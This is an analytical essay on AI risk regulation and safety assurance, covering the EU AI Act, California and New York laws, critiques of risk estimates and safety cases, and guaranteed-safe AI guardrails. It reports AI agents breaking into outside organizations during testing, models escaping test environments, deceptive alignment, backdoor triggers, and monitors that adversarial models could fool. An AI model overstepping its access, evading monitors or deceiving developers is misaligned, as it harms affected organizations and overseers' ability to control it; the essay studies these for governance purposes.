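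Under the Code, the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable using risk tiers that it defines itself, which are unrelated to the tiers in the Act. It must define them by what a model can do, and it may add risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable and take its risk analysis into account. The Code sets no maximum probability, so a developer that estimated a 2% yearly chance of a major cyberattack would not automatically have exceeded any limit.

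Ziosi and colleagues describe setting the criteria for acceptable risk as part of the first stage of risk management, before anyone identifies or analyzes particular risks. The Code requires a developer to have a framework with its tiers in place at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. The developer may revise the tiers later if it records how and why they changed and gives the regulator the new version within five business days of confirming it. The Code does not forbid a developer from moving a threshold as its models approach it, but the regulator can see whether this happened.

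The decision must include a safety margin for errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model's abilities and safeguard failures. The Code mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments as one factor, and Anthropic had to raise the two ratings in August, so its next assessment should have a wider margin.

If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. If the model is already on the market, the developer may have to restrict access to it or withdraw it. Safeguards can include techniques that give quantitative safety guarantees, but the Code does not require these techniques.

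The developer explains its decision in a Model Report, which it sends to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The developer must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable, provide the supporting test results, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report is therefore close to a safety case with some of its defeaters identified in advance. It must also compare the risk with and without safeguards and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. The AI Office normally sees the report without redactions, while the public gets at most a summary.

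Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process or the developer searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. If it cannot find anyone, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty. The Code does not require evaluators to check the developer's risk model or its estimate of probability, so outsiders could confirm the test scores without anyone outside the company examining how it concluded from them that harm was unlikely.

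### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce them only a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million. The office can also commission independent evaluations, so it could fill the gap left by the Code by having someone check a developer's estimate.

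The EU's AI Office has few staff to enforce the AI Act. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the regulators.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had broken into outside organizations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Lawyers disagree about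 the law's reach (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Companies that signed the Code agreed to manage risk during development as well as after release, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments, safety and security since the incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter to EU leaders from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about things like computing power and test results. That seems right, because a request for information can show regulators that a company changed its estimate,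 but they need their own access and expertise to judge whether the new estimate is better.

### From the Seoul commitments to California's law

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Each company chose its own thresholds and could define them by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways, so none had to state a probability. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But outside review was optional, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments.

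California made part of this practice mandatory with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025. The act applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, so it does not cover a very capable model trained with less computation. It puts most of the duties on developers with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

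The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight,
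- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition would probably not cover a cyberattack that human criminals closely direct with a model's help, however much damage it did. Most of SaferAI's cyber scenarios are attacks of this kind. The definition gives a number for the size of the harm but not for its probability, so lawyers might disagree about whether a chance of one in a thousand is "material".

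A large developer must write and publish a framework that explains how it sets its thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors, but the law does not require it to hire any assessors. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the bill, which used a threshold of 100 deaths, prescribed no particular standards for safety plans. The final law lists more topics for developers to cover but still lets them set the standards.

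A large developer that releases a new model must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these internal-use summaries through records requests, but the state could learn from them that a developer has a powerful unreleased model.

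Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The four Claude break-ins would probably not qualify, because the law covers only incidents that involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The European Code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one is hurt, so the same break-ins might well qualify under it.

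If a developer breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under European law. A developer can also withdraw a commitment before breaking it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law thus enforces current commitments but gives companies a reason to keep them modest.

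Under the ban on misleading statements, a company could be liable for publishing a "very low" risk rating it does not believe, although the law protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban may also discourage companies from publishing numerical estimates, because it is easier to show that "below 0.1%" contradicts a company's internal records than to show the same for "very low".

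Nobody routinely checks the estimates. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees responsible for assessing these risks if they report a serious danger, and they are the people most likely to know that an estimate is wrong.

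### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the final version, which is less strict than earlier ones, on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as similar to California's law in many respects. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

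New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish transparency reports and safety plans that explain how they handle risks. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. The final law leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

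New York goes further than California in one respect, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer its law and large developers will pay toward the cost of oversight. The office can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and could use them to make some of the requirements more specific. Davis Polk notes that it will share enforcement with the attorney general. Because the law doesn't require audits, however, the office will depend heavily on what developers choose to test and report.

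### Early access and outside auditors in Washington

On paper, federal policy relies on voluntary agreements. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate legal power, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

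The government has thus shown that it can take a model off the market, which neither state law provides for. But developers and the public do not know how much risk would lead it to do so again. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If officials use a probability or a capability threshold to decide, outsiders cannot see it or check whether they apply it consistently.

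Companies signed another set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

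Auditors could add a check that SB 53 and the RAISE Act lack, but their value will depend on what they examine. The companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may begin without common standards to apply. An audit of internal controls might also show only that a company followed its procedure for estimating risk, not that the estimate was reasonable. Neither deadline requires anyone to estimate a probability or set a limit on risk.

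### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a much stricter federal law. It would require frontier companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their labs. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

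Evaluators inside a company could examine the reasoning behind an estimate and might learn about incidents that a published report leaves out. If the government had the power to block training, it could act before a dangerous model existed. But unless the law required numbers, mandatory assessments could still rate risk with words like "low", as they can in Europe. To block training consistently, the government would also need to decide how much risk is too much.

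David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. Compliance costs could have this effect by protecting large companies from new competitors. A cost of $20 million a year, for example, would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. An exemption for smaller companies, like California's revenue threshold, would reduce this effect. Large companies could also benefit if they wrote the testing standards or chose lenient evaluators.

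The objection is less convincing when applied to the power to block training, which would first affect the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. These companies now set their own limits under both the European Code and California's law, and a regulator that could overrule them would reduce their freedom. But if the regulator adopted the companies' own thresholds, the companies would still decide how much risk everyone else has to accept.

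## Why do critics object to putting risk estimates in place of verification?

Critics object that estimates of AI risk rest on little evidence, and that companies use them to avoid stricter engineering checks. They disagree about what should change. Some would keep probabilities of extinction out of public policy, while others complain that developers refuse to publish any. Most want established engineering methods, or judgment by someone other than the developer, and few ask for mathematical proof.

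### Numbers without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object specifically to governments citing the probability that AI will cause human extinction as a reason for burdensome restrictions, such as limits on open-weight models. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecast provides one only if the forecaster can explain how they arrived at it.

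A forecaster could base a probability on past frequencies, as car insurers do with records of similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction caused by AI. A forecaster could also derive a probability from theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how much rarer larger ones are, so they can extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. No comparable theory covers how AI will develop or how well people will control it.

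That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another.

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

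Few participants changed their minds, and the highest figure in the table is at least 100 times the lowest.

Past accuracy would not show which forecasters to trust, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two give different answers on only 1% of questions, and their scores on those differ very little. If they answered different questions, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under a common scoring rule. If they answered the same questions, somewhat more than 100,000 each would be enough, but nobody has a track record that long.

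Defenders of forecasting reply that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model would cost 10 billion dollars and halve the chance of a catastrophe costing 10 trillion. The delay is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.2%. A government that weighs costs against benefits and refuses the delay is acting as if the chance were lower, whether or not it names a figure. This shows that governments cannot avoid taking a position on the risk, but it doesn't make the available forecasts more accurate.

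Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. That excludes any expensive precaution whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe. A reader commented below their essay that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also work out well if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Better forecasts would not settle this part of the dispute, because it is about political principle.

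Disagreement among forecasters matters more for some decisions than for others. If a precaution were worthwhile at any extinction risk above 0.2%, at least half of each group in the tournament would have had reason to support it. If the threshold were 2%, at least half of the AI experts would still have supported it, but at least three-quarters of the superforecasters would have opposed it.

Avoiding numbers can hide this kind of disagreement. In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officers, assessed a CIA plan to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War*, an account of a talk by political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, they chose this wording over "a three-out-of-ten chance". Many readers would take "fair" to mean better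 odds than that. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs that April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

A figure of 30% would have made the Chiefs' doubts harder to miss, but it might not have stopped the invasion. The planners later moved the landing site, so the estimate no longer described the actual operation. A bare "30%" would also have left out two points that the Chiefs had stated plainly. They wrote that ultimate success would require a sizable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, and that they knew the exiles' fighting ability only from second- and third-hand reports.

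The Challenger disaster shows how a risk estimate can give false comfort. The space shuttle broke apart in January 1986, on the program's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Over 25 flights, the managers' figure implies a 0.025% chance of at least one loss, and the engineers' figure implies about 22%. The 24 earlier successes could not have justified the managers' confidence, because that record only supports a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the chance of a loss per flight.

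A numerical estimate would have revealed doubt about the Bay of Pigs invasion, but the NASA managers' figure hid their engineers' disagreement and was not based on flight experience. A probability is useful to a decision-maker if it comes with its range, its derivation and any dissent. SaferAI's cyberattack models meet most of that standard, so readers can see how weak some of the estimates are.

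Narayanan and Kapoor's objection remains strong for catastrophes without precedent. It applies to low estimates as well as high ones, because a developer who puts the yearly chance of such a catastrophe below one in ten million has no more relevant history to draw on than a forecaster who puts it at 10%. The objection is much weaker for harms with a historical record, such as ransomware attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can demonstrate their skill at these over time.

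### Familiar terms, weaker standards

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, want numerical risk thresholds for AI but object to the AI industry setting them. They look to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, as a model. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and then let others decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered equivalent to the risks people accept in daily life.

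Khlaaf and West, both at the AI Now Institute, accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism". By this they mean that developers use the vocabulary of safety engineering but change what it refers to, so that a system can appear to meet a standard that nobody has applied to it. They name several established practices that they think developers are displacing:

- MIL-STD-882 is the US military's standard for system safety. Engineers must eliminate hazards where possible and minimize the risk from the rest, and the standard defines how much risk is acceptable.
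- Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) limit how often a safety function may fail when something calls on it. The lowest level, SIL 1, allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases, and the highest, SIL 4, in 0.001% to 0.01%.
- Test and evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the process of checking that a system meets its specification and also does its intended job, in its real setting, without unacceptable risk.
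- Hazard analysis covers methods such as fault trees, with which engineers work out how parts of a system could fail and what would follow.

Developers instead offer general capability tests and red-teaming. Khlaaf and West contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify each aircraft design against specific requirements and have no general test for vehicles. Similarly, a model's score on a set of puzzles doesn't show whether it can reliably identify military targets. Khlaaf and West criticize a US Defense Department task force for evaluating AI models by their general capabilities instead of starting from the department's own safety practices.

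They also think developers have misunderstood the safety case. In traditional practice, the risk threshold is set first, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind planned to use a safety case to set its target for robustness, which reverses the order. Google DeepMind's later frameworks require a review of the safety case before release, which is closer to normal practice, but the company still decides what counts as adequate.

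AI monitors may fall short of even SIL 1, the lowest level on the SIL scale, which requires a safety system to work at least 90% of the times it is needed. METR reported that monitors caught more than 80% of attempts at misbehavior in artificial scenarios, which does not establish that they meet this threshold. The comparison is rough because, unlike a pressure valve, a monitor can face an adversary who studies it to raise its failure rate.

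Developers can answer that these standards assume a specified use, which a general-purpose model lacks. Nobody can write a complete hazard analysis for a product that people use for everything from poetry to chemistry. Capability tests also examine whether a product could give its users the knowledge to cause a catastrophe, which the older standards mostly leave out. Khlaaf and West accept that such tests can be constructive when testers combine them with systematic safety analysis. They also treat fears about autonomous AI behavior as speculative, but this part of their argument is less convincing now, because they were writing in April 2025, before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems.

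But the developers' answer does not cover the case that most worries Khlaaf and West, where someone builds a general-purpose model into a weapon or a power plant. That use is specific and already has a standard. If engineers cannot show that the model meets it, the natural conclusion is that the model is unfit for the job. Neural networks are hard to verify, but that does not justify accepting weaker evidence for them than for other components. Khlaaf and West add that military standards often set precedents for civilian ones, so a concession made for defense could spread.

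Their argument is less helpful for a chatbot that might assist a poisoner. They want elected bodies, courts and civil society to agree on a threshold, and they concede that this can take years or decades. Even then, someone would have to show that the model was below the threshold, using the same scarce evidence that developers have now.

### Arguments that assume their conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, began studying safety cases after she advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and heard many people propose them as the solution for offshore drilling. She ended up opposing them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe,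 and Leveson thinks reviewers suffer from the same bias.

In a mailing-list discussion headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) described a conversation with a European regulator. He said the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand, so they accepted companies' probabilistic arguments that the systems would meet their targets. When she asked how regulators could know whether the results were even reasonable if they did not understand the designs, he had no answer.

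Leveson also doubted that regulators had enough staff to examine each argument. Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She preferred prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator uses past failures to decide what steps a company must take. Civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety program work this way, and both have excellent safety records.

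The best-known example of what she feared is the loss of a British military reconnaissance plane, a Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

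Thirty years without a fire of this kind is limited evidence of safety. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate is still one fire every ten years across the fleet. The rule also assumes a constant rate, but the planes were aging, and the air force was flying them more intensively than before.

Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, gave more detail in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The original manufacturers had written the safety case without involving the people who flew and maintained the planes. When officials signed it off during a slide presentation, 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one. People who expected to find the planes safe did not pursue evidence that they weren't, so the failure was not simply that nobody could have imagined the hazard.

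Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", but he wanted to keep safety cases, which he considers "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house with the help of front-line staff, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The new name did not catch on, and Feakins and colleagues note that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

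Some defenders of safety cases accept part of Leveson's criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety researchers at the University of York, deny that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Andrew Rae, then also at York, replied to Leveson that prescriptive rules still require judgment, because someone has to decide whether a rule suits the system. He considered safety cases sound when used properly, but doubted that any industry except perhaps rail was using them that way.

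Leveson's alternative is harder to apply to frontier AI because there have been few accidents from which regulators could derive rules. Her approach works well where there has been an accident. A rule that testers must confirm that a model has no internet access before a simulated hacking test would take little effort to follow, and it might have prevented the four Claude break-ins. Regulators could collect such rules without waiting for developers to write better safety cases.

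Several researchers at York have tried to make developers look for flaws in a safety case as they write it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as an example. The team first proposes that the pump is safe for routine use because they have dealt with the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Before adding detail, they must look for challenges to this step, such as a missing hazard, and resolve them. They do the same at every level of the argument. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and the team updates it when the pump or its use changes.

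Hawkins also keeps the argument about hazards separate from the reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the competence of the staff. When the two are mixed, the safety case gets longer and readers lose track of the main risks, as Haddon-Cave found with military safety cases.

Feakins and colleagues apply similar methods to frontier AI. A developer would first identify hazardous events, then remove each hazard if possible or reduce its likelihood or severity if not. It would track the hazards in a log and name a person responsible for accepting the risk that remains. Their worked example covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals, and help with weapons of mass destruction. To address the weapons hazard, a developer might begin with the weapons-related material in the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and add safeguards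 for requests that still get through.

Another York proposal, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, has a wider scope. Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, who published it in 2025, want a safety case to consider safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness, to connect the technical evidence with the social setting in which people use the system, and to follow established principles such as matching effort to risk. Khlaaf and West object that the proposal still lacks concrete risk thresholds.

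These methods would make it harder to leave a known hazard unresolved, as officials did with the Nimrod. They are less effective against hazards nobody has listed. Suppose two listed hazards each carry a 0.1% risk and the unlisted ones together carry 0.5%. If the developer reduces both listed risks tenfold, the total falls only from 0.7% to 0.52%.

It is also uncertain how much bias the methods would remove. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Rae suggested that opponents in the dispute design experiments together, for example to find out whether reviewers miss more errors after hearing that a system is probably safe. Such results would be more useful than another exchange of accident statistics, which cannot show which kind of regulation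 works because industries differ in too many other ways.

### Developers as judges of their own risk

Bias is a greater concern when whoever makes the argument also profits from its conclusion. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) reviews safety frameworks that five AI companies published between December 2023 and March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, published the essay as its authors' own view. They expect superintelligence built with today's level of understanding to end in disaster, but their criticism of the frameworks does not depend on that.

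Critics first object to wording that treats test results as facts. Google DeepMind, for example, described its precautions for models that "pose risks of severe harm", when it could only mean models it had assessed as posing such risks. The difference matters because tests can miss dangerous abilities. Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous ability, and the tests detect that ability 80% of the time with no false alarms. A model that passes still has about an 8% chance of being dangerous. A framework that classes it as below the threshold ignores that remaining risk.

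Collman and colleagues also distinguish identifying risks from estimating total risk. A company can address every threat it has identified and still not know how much danger remains. They point out that Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because, it said, the risk was not yet well understood. They argue that a poorly understood risk should be included with a wide estimate.

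Critics suspect that commercial pressure explains these gaps, since an honest estimate might alarm investors and lawmakers. That is hard to test, and the gaps would be just as serious if they were honest mistakes. The critics want each company to publish estimates of the total risk it is creating, the reliability of its safeguards and the error rates of its tests, along with the amount of remaining risk it will accept and the reasoning behind each figure.

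Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably call such figures guesses. Collman and colleagues agree that they might be, but want them made public so that others can criticize them. These positions can be reconciled because the estimates serve different purposes. A government that restricts an industry because of a probability needs that probability to be well founded, but a company's estimate of its own risk is useful even if it is badly wrong, because it shows what the company believes while it goes ahead. The developer would have to explain why it was continuing if it put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, or how it could know the chance was as low as 0.001%.

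Companies that report their own numbers would be tempted to understate their risks, so outsiders need to check the estimates. Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them are a step in this direction, but the reports still rate risk in words instead of numbers, and the reviews depend largely on Anthropic's invitation. Collman and colleagues would accept estimates disclosed only in closed sessions, provided that the auditors and regulators present had the skill to spot inadequate work and the power to stop it.

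Giving reviewers the skill to assess frontier models may be harder than giving them the power to do so. Leveson's question to the European regulator applies to any reviewer of these models, because even the developers have a limited understanding of how they work. An independent reviewer can correct for a company's self-interest, but not for gaps in understanding that they both have.

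## What could proofs and guaranteed bounds provide instead?

A reviewer can check a mathematical proof without knowing how anyone found it, so proofs could partly answer Leveson's worry about regulators who approve designs they do not understand. Today, proofs could guarantee the behavior of some of the software around an AI model, but nobody knows how to prove that a large model will not cause a catastrophe. Any guarantee about the real world also still depends on estimates of whether its assumptions hold.

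### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that advanced AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, and produces evidence that others can audit.

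Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a 100-liter chemical tank. In the world model, an open valve adds at most 8 liters a minute, a closed valve adds nothing, and the factory draws off 0 to 5 liters a minute. The specification is that the tank never holds more than 100 liters. A simple program, the gatekeeper, reads the level once a minute and keeps the valve shut for that minute if the level is above 92.

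The verifier checks two cases. If the level is 92 liters or lower, it can rise to 100 at most. If it is above 92, the valve is shut and the level cannot rise. A tank that starts at or below 100 liters therefore never exceeds 100. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof relies only on the gatekeeper. By comparison, 3,000 minutes without an overflow would only bound the overflow rate at about one in a thousand per minute, by the rule of three.

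The model is deliberately pessimistic, since it allows for minutes when the factory draws off nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such pessimism where feasible. They also require the world model to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. This is easy for a tank and extremely hard for a chatbot with millions of users.

A system can be called "guaranteed safe" if its developer has a proof that it meets its specification or a reliable upper limit on the probability of it violating the specification. Where neither is available, an estimate of such a limit also qualifies, provided it converges on a correct limit as the developer uses more computing power.

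Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that tests alone can justify high confidence in an AI system's safety. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A saboteur could also train a model to misbehave only when it sees a secret trigger, and hide the trigger so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This history is a good argument for understanding what one builds, but a weaker one for formal proof, because bridge engineers also relied on safety margins and measured loads.

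### The UK's Safeguarded AI program

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, has been trying to apply these ideas since mid-2024. Its *Safeguarded AI* program has a budget of £59 million, according to the program's page. Dalrymple, the program's first director, wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in areas like power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through verified gatekeepers. In April 2025, nine teams were working on guarantees for particular uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

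The plan has since changed a lot. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably learn to write proofs without a dedicated team to train them. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for that training into software tools. It also cancelled the next phase of its work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that this hope had proved false. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

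Much of the program's output so far is groundwork. The directory of theory teams on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* site lists 22 projects, 15 of them still active. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A team working on drug supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The open-source toolkit is still under construction.

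ARIA has also chosen eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sets out eight-week cycles in which each team spends six weeks building and proving a component, and an independent red team then attacks it for a week. The results would be useful evidence about how well proofs hold up in practice. The program ends in late 2027 and now targets software and hardware, not the behavior of frontier models. This change also shows a limit of the original proposal, because a gatekeeper can't protect people from an AI system that someone else runs without one.

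### The most cautious plausible theory

The tank proof needs a world model that someone has already written down. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether an AI system could bound the risk of an action while still unsure how the world works. Their guardrail would estimate that bound each time the AI proposes an action and block the action if the bound is too high.

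The argument for a guaranteed bound starts from a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one member is right, but no one knows which. Averaging the members' predictions may miss a danger that only the right member foresees. The committee can instead act on the highest prediction of harm, which cannot understate the risk because it is at least as high as the right member's prediction.

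Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail uses Bayes' theorem to weigh them. Each theory has a prior probability before any data arrive and a posterior probability afterwards. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories ranked above it. Here is an invented case with four theories and one proposed action.

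| Theory | Posterior | Share of running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 2% |
| C | 9% | 9.1% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 1% | 90% |

The average prediction, weighted by posterior probability, is about 3.4%. With $\alpha$ at 2%, the guardrail keeps A, B and C, drops D, and takes the highest remaining prediction, 20%. If the limit on acceptable risk were 5%, a guardrail that used the average would allow the action, but this one would block it.

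The theorem gives the conditions under which this works. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its prior probability and $S_\alpha$ the set of theories the guardrail keeps. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in S_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

for every action at every time. The argument is short. Data that come from the true theory seldom make it look implausible, and the chance that its posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. Otherwise its posterior stays above $\alpha$. Since the running total can't exceed 1, the guardrail then always keeps the true theory, and the highest prediction in the set is at least as high as the true one.

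If the four theories began with equal priors of 25%, setting $\alpha$ to 2% would make the bound valid with a probability of at least 92%, because $1 - 0.02/0.25 = 0.92$. Raising that probability to 99.9% would require an $\alpha$ below 0.025%. The bound would then be more likely to be valid but less useful, because the guardrail would also keep D and the bound would rise to 90%.

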